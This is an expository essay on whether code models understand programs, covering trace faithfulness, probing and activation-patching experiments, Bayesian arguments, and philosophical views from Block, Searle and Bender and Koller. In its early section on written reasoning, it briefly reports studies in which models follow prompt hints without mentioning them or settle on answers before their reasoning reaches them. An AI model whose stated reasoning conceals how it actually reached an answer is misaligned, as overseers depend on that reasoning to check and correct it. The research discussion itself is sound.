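When an expert finds a flaw in a model's explanation, the model may still have computed its answer in another way. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) show that this can happen in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on artificial school mathematics problems whose written steps could all be checked by software. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working.

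They then trained other models on solution steps from unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, yet they correctly answered 82% of problems no longer than those in training. Most of the correct answers were on short problems. Since the written steps were for the wrong problem, the models must have found the answers another way. Llama 3.2's computation could likewise be better than some of its flawed explanations suggest, though the mathematics models were far smaller and had unusual training.

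Even a sound explanation may not show how a model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that nine open models often settled on an answer before their written reasoning reached it. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's prompt asked for a completed prediction and an explanation of it, so a model could give the output first, and an explanation written afterwards could not have helped it find that output.

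*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which models followed a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their written reasoning. It also cites evidence that this reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. A model may be able to trace four passes of `sum_even` without writing any steps, but it probably needs them for a loop with hundreds of passes, so its reasoning about the longer loop is more likely to be trustworthy.

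Researchers can test whether a model uses its written reasoning by altering that reasoning and letting the model continue. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) examines whether the reasoning determines the answer, whether it contains everything relevant from the prompt, and whether changing it changes the answer. For `sum_even`, a researcher could change the total after the third pass from 2 to 12. An answer of 16 would mean the model used the written total. An answer of 6 would be less clear, because the model might have ignored the written total or corrected it.

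A fixed format makes the steps easier to check. *CWM* (2025) describes a model that can write a line-by-line trace of a program's execution, which a computer can compare with a real run. One version scored 87.3% on CRUXEval when it wrote the full trace. These traces averaged 497 tokens, compared with 1,164 for reasoning in ordinary language.

### Reasoning forwards and backwards

Another way to test whether a model follows a program is to ask it for an input that produces a given behaviour. In *The Path Not Taken*, Hasanov, Sibat and colleagues (2026) built 445 pairs of tasks from the functions in three public benchmarks. In the forward task, a model receives a program and an input and must say exactly which lines run. In the backward task, it must change the input so that the program enters a branch it had skipped.

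When `sum_even` runs on the list `[1, 3]`, the line `total += n` never runs. A model passes the forward task if it lists the lines that run and leaves this one out. It passes the backward task if it suggests a list that makes the line run, such as `[1, 4]`.

The table gives results for a single attempt. The last column covers PythonSaga, whose programs have more complicated branches and loops.

| Model | HumanEval: forward | HumanEval: backward | HumanEval: both | PythonSaga: both |
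|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 84% | 69% | 55.3% |
| Grok-4 Reasoning | 78% | 85% | 65% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79% | 77% | 59% | 29.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 69% | 41% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11% | 64% | 8% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% | 21% | 0% | 0.0% |

Success on both tasks rules out some simple explanations. Llama-3.2-3B reached the missing branch in 21% of cases but never listed the right lines, so a model can sometimes pass the backward task by luck. Memorising a benchmark's inputs and outputs would help little with the forward task, where the model has to list lines of code. It could still help with the backward task, because HumanEval publishes several test inputs per function, and one that the model wasn't given may reach the missing branch.

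Hasanov and colleagues argue that the two tasks together test whether a model has one consistent picture of how a program runs. The scores for passing both tasks give little support to this. If success on one task were independent of success on the other, Claude Sonnet 4 would pass both on about 70% (0.83 × 0.84) of the HumanEval functions, and it actually passed both on 69%. The same calculation gives 66% for Grok-4 and 61% for GPT-5 Mini, also close to their actual scores.

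If the models had used the same understanding of a program for both tasks, they should have succeeded at both more often. Claude's joint score could have been as high as 83%. However, the failures may have had little to do with understanding. The researchers found that many forward errors came from misread instructions or skipped statements, while some models failed the backward task because they gave no answer or used the wrong format. Such mistakes would weaken the link between the two tasks even for a model that understood every program.

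### Reading program state from a model's activations

Researchers who don't want to rely on what a model writes can examine its activations, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each token as the text passes through its layers. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from these numbers. For `sum_even`, the fact might be the value of `total` after the third pass. If *h* is the list of activations, a linear probe computes

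*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*),

where *p* gives a probability for each possible value, and *W* and *b* are numbers that the probe learns from examples. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities. Researchers then test the probe on programs that it did not train on.

The best-known study of this kind is Jin and Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023). They trained a model of 350 million parameters on programs in Karel, a teaching language in which commands move a robot around a grid. Each of the 500,000 training texts showed five grids before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The texts never showed the robot's position partway through a run.

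Jin and Rinard's model, trained only to predict the next token, wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new before-and-after examples. They trained probes to read the model as it wrote and recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes became more accurate during the second half of training, as the model got better at writing correct programs.

However, even if the activations recorded only the commands so far, a powerful enough probe could learn what each command does and calculate where the robot is. To control for this, Jin and Rinard kept the activations and changed the meanings of the commands. In one version, they swapped left and right. In the other, they gave every command a new meaning, so that the one for turning right moved the robot forward. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the activations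 held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones.

| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the new probes did worse, which is evidence that the activations reflected what the commands actually do. But their accuracy fell only modestly. The most powerful probe still scored 76.1% when every command's meaning had changed, so much of a probe's accuracy can come from the probe itself rather than from the activations.

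The larger falls in the last column are also weaker evidence than they look, because changing all the meanings probably made the robot's direction harder to predict from any record. Two of the five commands turn the robot in the real language, but four did after the change. Exchanging left and right avoids this problem, and it produced falls of only 1.7 to 5.9 points. The programs also had no loops or conditions, so the result is little evidence about whether models can follow code like `sum_even`.

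More recently, *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) used linear probes on models working as coding agents and found representations of programs that the models had not been trained to form.

### Changing the activations

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, prove this with a simple example. Suppose the right answer *Z* is 0 or 1, and a model gives the answer 0 a score of 0 and the answer 1 a score of *Z* − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model always answers 0. A probe could still recover *Z* from the scores every time, even though the model's answer doesn't depend on *Z*.

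To find out what a piece of information in a model does, researchers have to change it and watch the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha gave Pythia-1.4B lists that paired names with tasks, followed by distracting text, and asked for the task that belonged to one name. When a probe reading the model's activations disagreed with the model's answer, they shifted the activations towards the probe's answer. In the fully trained model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors and raised overall accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%. Random shifts of the same size corrected 21 errors. Changing the activations can therefore change the answer, but the researchers note that the model may not normally use the direction along which they shifted them.

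Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, came closer to showing how a model follows a program. They trained a small model on programs of 17 lines that assign numbers or other variables, as in this shortened example:

```python
k = 2
j = k
w = j
```

The model had to give the value of a variable such as `w`, which required following the chain back to 2 and ignoring other assignments. It eventually succeeded on more than 99.9% of new programs.

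To see where the model kept the number, the researchers ran it on a second program that differed only in the first value, say `k = 7`. They copied some of the activations from this run into the run with `k = 2`. If the answer changed from 2 to 7, those activations carried the value the model was using. When they replaced only the part that seemed to encode numbers, the answer changed as predicted 92% of the time, compared with 87% for the part that encoded variable names.

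The same experiments showed that the model did not always follow the chain. Early in training, it learned to answer with the number on the first or second line, and this shortcut alone brought its accuracy to 56%. It later learned to follow assignments, but it kept the shortcut for programs whose answer was on the first line. So a model with nearly perfect accuracy was tracking variables on some programs and relying on position on others, and its answers did not show which method it had used.

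Wu, Geiger and Millière's model learned from text alone, yet it developed a mechanism for passing values along a chain. This counts against the strong sceptical claim in *Thinking Machines* (2025) that language models only seem to keep track of a program's state, because they have absorbed the regularities of written code and do not simulate its execution. But the model trained only on these programs, and a large model trained on billions of ordinary files may have less need for such a mechanism.

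In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied models that people use for code, mainly Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They paired short programs containing a loop with versions that wrote out every pass. A probe could read the right answer from the model's activations at about the same layer for both versions. To test whether the model itself could use that information, they copied the activations into a run whose prompt contained the question but not the code, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. On average, this first worked 10.7 layers after the probe had first succeeded, which is more than a third of the model's depth. The answer failed to become usable at any layer more often for the written-out programs than for the loops.

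The researchers also copied part of the computation in two late layers from the loop version into the matching written-out version. This corrected 13 of 70 wrong answers, while copying from a random program corrected none. They identify these layers as a source of the loop version's advantage. However, both programs in a pair have the same answer, so the copying may have just transferred the answer. A stronger test would copy from a loop with the same structure but a different result.

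### Telling recall from computation

Other researchers have looked for internal differences between recalling and reasoning. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations can separate questions that need reasoning from questions that need factual recall. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), disabling the parts of a model linked to recall lowered accuracy on factual questions and left reasoning intact, and disabling the parts linked to reasoning had the opposite effect.

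That study used 30 language puzzles to test reasoning and 30 questions about facts on entities to test recall. The two sets differ in subject and form, so the parts of the model it found may be specific to puzzles and facts rather than to reasoning and recall. For code, the useful comparison is between two models that give the same answer to the same program when only one has seen the program before. Meeus and colleagues detected functional memorisation using versions of OLMo 3 from before and after a late stage of training. Those versions would suit this comparison because anyone can inspect their activations.

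## What stable behaviour can and cannot show about understanding

Outsiders can't examine the activations of most leading models, so claims that a code model understands programs usually rest on its behaviour. The argument from consistency under rewriting runs as follows:

1. The model gives equivalent answers to a task and to meaning-preserving rewrites of it.
2. If the model understood the task, that would explain its answers.
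3. No rival explanation accounts for them as well.
4. So the model probably understands the task.

Philosophers call this an inference to the best explanation. A doctor reasons the same way from symptoms to a disease, and may be wrong even when every symptom is real.

The first premise, that the model behaves consistently, has to be measured. Average scores can hide inconsistency, as they did for Qwen2.5-Coder on Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's rewritten contest programs. Tests that miss differences between programs can also make a model look more consistent than it is.

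The second premise depends on the assumption that understanding makes consistent answers likely. That link is weaker than it seems, because people who understand a programming language still misread oddly written code. Some philosophers raise the more fundamental objection that a computer program's answers never come from understanding, however good they are.

Most sceptics about code models dispute the third premise. Recall of surface text is a weak rival to understanding as an explanation of stable answers, but stored logic is a much better one because it predicts nearly the same answers. A model would also give stable answers if it relied on an unchanged cue, such as the function's name, or gave the same answer to everything.

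### An example with invented probabilities

How much a consistent result should change someone's mind depends on how likely each explanation made it. The numbers in this example are invented and are not estimates for any real model. Suppose that semantic grasp, surface recall and stored logic are equally likely at first, and that they would lead to consistent answers with probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.85. By Bayes' rule, we multiply each explanation's starting probability by its chance of producing the result, then divide by the sum of the three products. The equal starting probabilities cancel, so semantic grasp ends up at

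0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.85) ≈ 0.44.

Now suppose the model also succeeds on meaning-changing edits, which the three explanations would lead to with probabilities of 0.85, 0.1 and 0.3.

| Explanation | At first | After consistent answers | After success on edits too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic grasp | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Surface recall | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Stored logic | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

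Consistency more than halves the probability of surface recall but barely separates semantic grasp from stored logic. Each consistent answer multiplies the odds of semantic grasp against stored logic by 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, while success on the edits multiplies them by 0.85/0.3, or about 2.8. It would take 19 independent consistent answers to shift the odds as far as success on the edits does. Rewrites of one task are not independent, since a model that handles one set of new names will probably handle the next.

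The last column assumes that the two results are independent given each explanation, so once we know which explanation is true of a model, its consistency doesn't help predict whether it will pass the edits. This is doubtful for stored logic, because a model that has stored many variants of a procedure is more likely both to stay consistent across rewrites and to have stored the edited version, as with `sum_odd`. If a consistent model with stored logic passed the edits with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the final figures would be 0.59 for semantic grasp, 0.02 for surface recall and 0.39 for stored logic.

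The starting probabilities also matter, and they depend partly on the risk of contamination. For a famous exercise, a sceptic might start with 0.1 for semantic grasp, 0.3 for surface recall and 0.6 for stored logic. The same two results would leave stored logic ahead, at 0.64 against 0.32 for semantic grasp. On a held-out task, the sceptic would have less reason to start with these probabilities.

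The example is also simplified in that exactly one of the three explanations is right. A real model's behaviour may be explained by a combination of them, or by something nobody has thought of.

### Understanding as a reliable ability

People disagree about what understanding requires, so even someone who knew exactly how a model worked might not know whether to say it understands. On the simplest account, a model understands a kind of program if it can reliably predict what such programs do, repair them, and change its answer when the program changes.

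The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives a careful version of this account in order to attack it. In this version, intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be", including questions that nobody has asked. A code benchmark only samples the corresponding ability, so a model that passes it may still lack that ability.

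On this account, stored logic is one way of having the ability, but only for the tasks it covers. A consistent model that gets `sum_even` wrong in every version doesn't have the ability, and neither does one that fails when the task asks for odd numbers instead. Whether a model has the ability may be all that matters to people who only want to know if they can rely on it.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) uses "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of text, "comprehension" for learned associations that survive paraphrasing, and "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. By these definitions, a model that stays consistent under rewriting might comprehend a program without having reasoned about it. The paper also points out that whether a model needs to reason can depend on how much practice it has had. A model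 that has seen three questions of some type may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by following a familiar pattern.

### A machine that looks everything up

Block objects to the ability account by imagining a machine. A team of programmers lists every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. It then repeats the search with everything said so far. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but according to Block it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers who wrote them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

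*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that the nature of its linguistic behaviour matters, not the nature of its inner processes.

A more obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. If an hour-long conversation has 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the ability account is a claim about what intelligence is. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) treats this as a question of physics and calculates how much information space and time can hold and transmit. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), Shieber's summary of that work, says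 that a memorising machine could keep up a conversation for a few seconds at most.

Both can be right, since Block is refuting a definition and Shieber is asking what a good performance tells us about machines that could exist. For code models, Shieber's kind of argument gives strong reason to doubt that a model is looking up answers in a table, but no reason to doubt that it has stored the function's logic. A table of the outputs of `sum_even` for lists of ten whole numbers between −100 and 100 would need 201¹⁰ entries, or about 10²³, while the function itself fits in six lines. If a benchmark is short, the argument doesn't rule out a table either, because a table of the benchmark's answers would be small enough to store.

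Block also explains why learned solutions can mislead. Someone plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant, but they are no evidence of the player's intelligence because the moves are the grandmasters'. OLMo 3 was repeating a programmer's work in much the same way when it reproduced the commission rates for Varna. But Block thinks a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even if people designed it.

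Block also doesn't require those mechanisms to resemble ours, and allows that Martians who thought very differently could still be intelligent. The lookup machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of problem solving, but Block admits to being unable to say much more about it. The account therefore gives researchers a reason to look inside a model and one clear example of what would count against understanding, but it doesn't specify what they would have to find to show that a model understands.

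### Following rules for symbols

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) sets a higher standard. Searle imagines being locked in a room with Chinese writing and a book of English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. After enough practice, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, although he still doesn't know a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing he lacked, so it doesn't understand Chinese either, and that running a program is therefore never enough for understanding.

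A common reply is that the person is only part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and the notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The person would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

Functionalists are not persuaded by Searle's argument, because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, such as being caused by particular inputs, interacting with other states and leading to particular actions. If the memorised rules produced states that played the roles of understanding Chinese, a functionalist would say that something in the room understood Chinese, even if the English speaker didn't notice. Searle thinks this begs the question by assuming that the right program is enough for understanding, though his own argument assumes that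 no understanding could be present without the person being aware of it.

A functionalist can agree with Block about the lookup machine, because its entries don't interact as beliefs and inferences do. For `sum_even`, a functionalist would want an internal state that stands for `total`, changes when the loop reaches an even number and affects the final answer. Experiments that change a model's activations can test for such a state. Searle would deny that the model understands whatever the results, even if it never made a mistake. His Chinese room argument therefore can't help determine whether a particular model recalled a solution or worked it out.

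### What a program means and what its user wants

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, doubt that language models understand language because of how they learn. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what someone intends to communicate with it. In their example, a clever octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict how one islander replies to the other. It can keep up small talk, but when an islander describes a new coconut catapult or asks how to fight off a bear with two sticks, it doesn't know what the words refer to. They argue that a model trained only on the form of language is in the same position, and that more text won't help. They accept that memorised replies could still earn high scores on tests that don't require perfection.

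Their example for code is a model trained on all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs. It should fail when asked to run a program, because nothing in its training connects the code to what it does. In this example, they define a program's meaning much as the studies of code models do.

Bender and Koller also acknowledge that the unit tests in GitHub code weaken the example. A line such as `assert sum_even([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 6` gives an input and an output. They accept that a model could learn from such lines, but only if its developers had given it the ability to recognise and interpret tests. They would count this as partial grounding, a connection to something beyond form.

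Bender and Koller's argument was about models trained on form alone. That description no longer fits code models that are also trained with rewards for working programs. It does not fit the Karel model in Jin and Rinard's study either, because that model's training texts included inputs and outputs. The successes of the Karel model and of models trained on execution are therefore compatible with the argument.

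*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates Bender and Koller's argument to the distinction between linguistic meaning, which an expression has in any context, and speaker meaning, which is what a person intends to convey with it. Bender and Koller say this distinction matters less for programming languages, whose designers try to avoid ambiguity. For example, what `sum_even` returns for `[1, 2, 3, 4]` doesn't depend on what its programmer intended.

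Consistency under code rewrites is evidence only about the formal part of the job, which is following what a program does. The request for the program, though, is in English and comes from someone who wants something. "Add up the even entries" doesn't specify what to do if an entry is text, so a model could follow every line of a program and still misjudge what the user would want.

In *Philosophy of understanding*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found no conclusive reason to think that future models could never understand natural language, though it was not obvious to them that the models could. They conclude that scepticism about future models may be premature.

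### Learning meaning from assertions

Whether unit tests contain enough information to learn a language's semantics is partly a mathematical question. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, imagine a learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is an idealised version of reading many assertions. The learner uses the answers to build a representation μ(*e*) of each expression *e*. It succeeds if some procedure δ can compare these representations so that, for all valid expressions *e* and *e*′ in a context κ,

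⟦*e* | κ⟧ = ⟦*e*′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(*e*), μ(*e*′) | κ) is true.

Here ⟦*e* | κ⟧ is the value of *e* in context κ. The condition is stricter than consistency under rewriting, because a learner must treat expressions as equal if and only if their values are equal. A learner that treated all expressions as equal would be consistent but would fail to distinguish expressions with different values.

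Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it is valid, as `2 + 6` does in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value as *e*, and uses that string's position as μ(*e*). Two expressions then get the same number exactly when their values are equal.

Variables break this method, because the value of `x` depends on the code around it. To prove that no other method always works, Merrill and colleagues invent a family of languages that are like Python except for a hidden constant `M`, which is either a whole number or infinity. Each program has a different number in place of `n`:

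```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

The learner has to determine when `leq()` has the same value as `True`. If `M` is infinite, the two values are always the same. But the learner can make only finitely many queries before it settles on a representation. Suppose the largest `n` it queries is 1,000. It would get the same answers if `M` were 1,001, so it would build the same representations for both languages. For `n` = 2,000, however, `leq()` is true if `M` is infinite and false if `M` is 1,001, so the learner must be wrong about one of the languages.

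Merrill and colleagues take this as support for Bender and Koller's view that assertions need not provide enough information. The theorem is correct, but it is a weak argument against real code models. Python has no hidden constant, and the proof is about a learner that must succeed for every language in an infinite family. If `M` is known, the difficulty disappears. Even if it isn't, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough when `n` never exceeds a million, since each question can halve the range of possibilities. The definition also allows no errors, a standard no human programmer would meet.

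### Tests designed for people

People often infer understanding from a few good answers, and this usually works when they are judging other people. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways, so an exam can include a question to catch each one.

A keystone for a concept is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. But a model may interpret the concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about the concept on other questions. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name.

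A student who had memorised one printed version of `sum_even` would probably be lost if the names and the loop changed, so rewriting the code is a good way to catch rote learning in students. But a model may have trained on dozens of versions, and it can then pass the same test with a kind of memory that no student has.

Their evidence comes from subjects other than code. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and were correct 94.2% of the time. On the concepts they had defined correctly, their average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for recognising examples, 0.40 for producing them and 0.40 for editing them. The 0.55 means that the models got about 27% of the recognition questions wrong, because the researchers doubled the error rate to account for guessing, which would get half of those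 questions right.

To show that the tasks were not just too hard, Mancoridis and colleagues offer examples of errors that a person who understood the concept would not make. Scores from people on the same tasks would have been better evidence, since the argument is about how models differ from people. Occasional slips also count towards the potemkin rate, although people who understand a concept make them too.

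Two further tests show that one kind of consistency can be a poor guide to another. In the first, a model produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example was correct. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, o3-mini scored 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. In the second, the models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. Here o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with a potemkin rate of 0.66 against 0.46.

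### Slips and gaps in knowledge

Neither consistent nor inconsistent answers can settle whether a model understands a task. In the invented example, semantic grasp would lead to inconsistent answers with probability 0.1, surface recall with 0.7 and stored logic with 0.15. An inconsistent result would therefore lower the probability of semantic grasp from 0.33 to about 0.11, a larger change than a consistent result would cause.

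Programmers are also inconsistent across equivalent pieces of code. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) tested 73 people on small patterns that they called "atoms of confusion". People misread these patterns, such as `V1 = V2++;`, more often than plainer equivalents, such as `V1 = V2; V2 += 1;`. We wouldn't conclude from these mistakes that programmers don't understand the language.

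In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) asked programmers to explain their thinking and found that they could answer correctly without understanding the code, or incorrectly despite understanding it. Some participants had guessed the right output from clues such as test results.

Some of the code that confuses people also seems to be hard for models to predict. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of programmers' brain activity with the perplexity of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same programs. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative log-likelihood (NLL), so it is high when the model gives the text a low probability. It rose at the confusing patterns, and higher values went with a stronger brain response of a kind linked to unexpected but plausible sentence endings. This makes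 low scores on odd code harder to interpret, because code with a high NLL may be unfamiliar to the model, but it may also confuse people who have never seen either version.

Code that surprises a model doesn't always lead it to make an error, however, and newer models don't make all the mistakes that people make. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (Van de Wetering, Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3.5 on C++ code with and without such patterns. Several patterns that often confuse people, including `V2++`, had no visible effect on how well the models predicted outputs. The largest effect came from numbers in unusual notation. In C++, a leading zero marks a number in base eight, so `013` means eleven. GPT-5.3 predicted all five outputs correctly when the code used ordinary notation and only two when it didn't. With five programs per pattern, these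 results are only suggestive.

When the researchers asked GPT-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to explain the code instead, the answers were almost always right. The researchers suggest that models may explain code by recognising common patterns, without working through how it runs. But an explanation of a function's purpose can leave out the exact value a prediction depends on.

Linguists distinguish between competence, which is the correct method a person has for a task, and performance, which is how well the person carries it out with limited memory and attention. Suppose a model traces loops by the right method but slips on 1% of passes, and any slip makes the answer wrong. It will be right about 96% of the time on a loop with four passes (0.99⁴) but only about 37% of the time on one with a hundred (0.99¹⁰⁰), even though its competence is the same in both cases.

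If people used the distinction freely, they could excuse any failure. In Block's discussion of the lookup machine, a defender of the ability account might say that people could converse for ever if they had unlimited memory and never got tired, while the machine would reach the end of its list. Block agrees, but points out that this is a claim about the mechanisms inside people, and no longer just about their behaviour. In the same way, anyone who dismisses a code model's error as a slip is making a claim about how the model works, and needs some evidence for it.

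The pattern of errors can help distinguish slips from gaps in competence. Slips should become more common on longer programs, vary between runs of the same prompt, and become less common when the model writes out its steps. A gap in competence should produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, as when GraphCodeBERT treated `>` as the opposite of `<`. Some inconsistencies may have little to do with either. Chen and colleagues asked an older GPT-3 model to pick out its own continuation of a Wikipedia passage from five options, and it succeeded 26–31% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People might also struggle to predict their own next few words, however well they understood the passage.

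The errors with `013` are a mixed case. The models explained code with such numbers correctly 90% of the time, so they probably knew the rule about leading zeros. But their errors always came from reading the number as an ordinary decimal, which is also the mistake one would expect from a hurried programmer.
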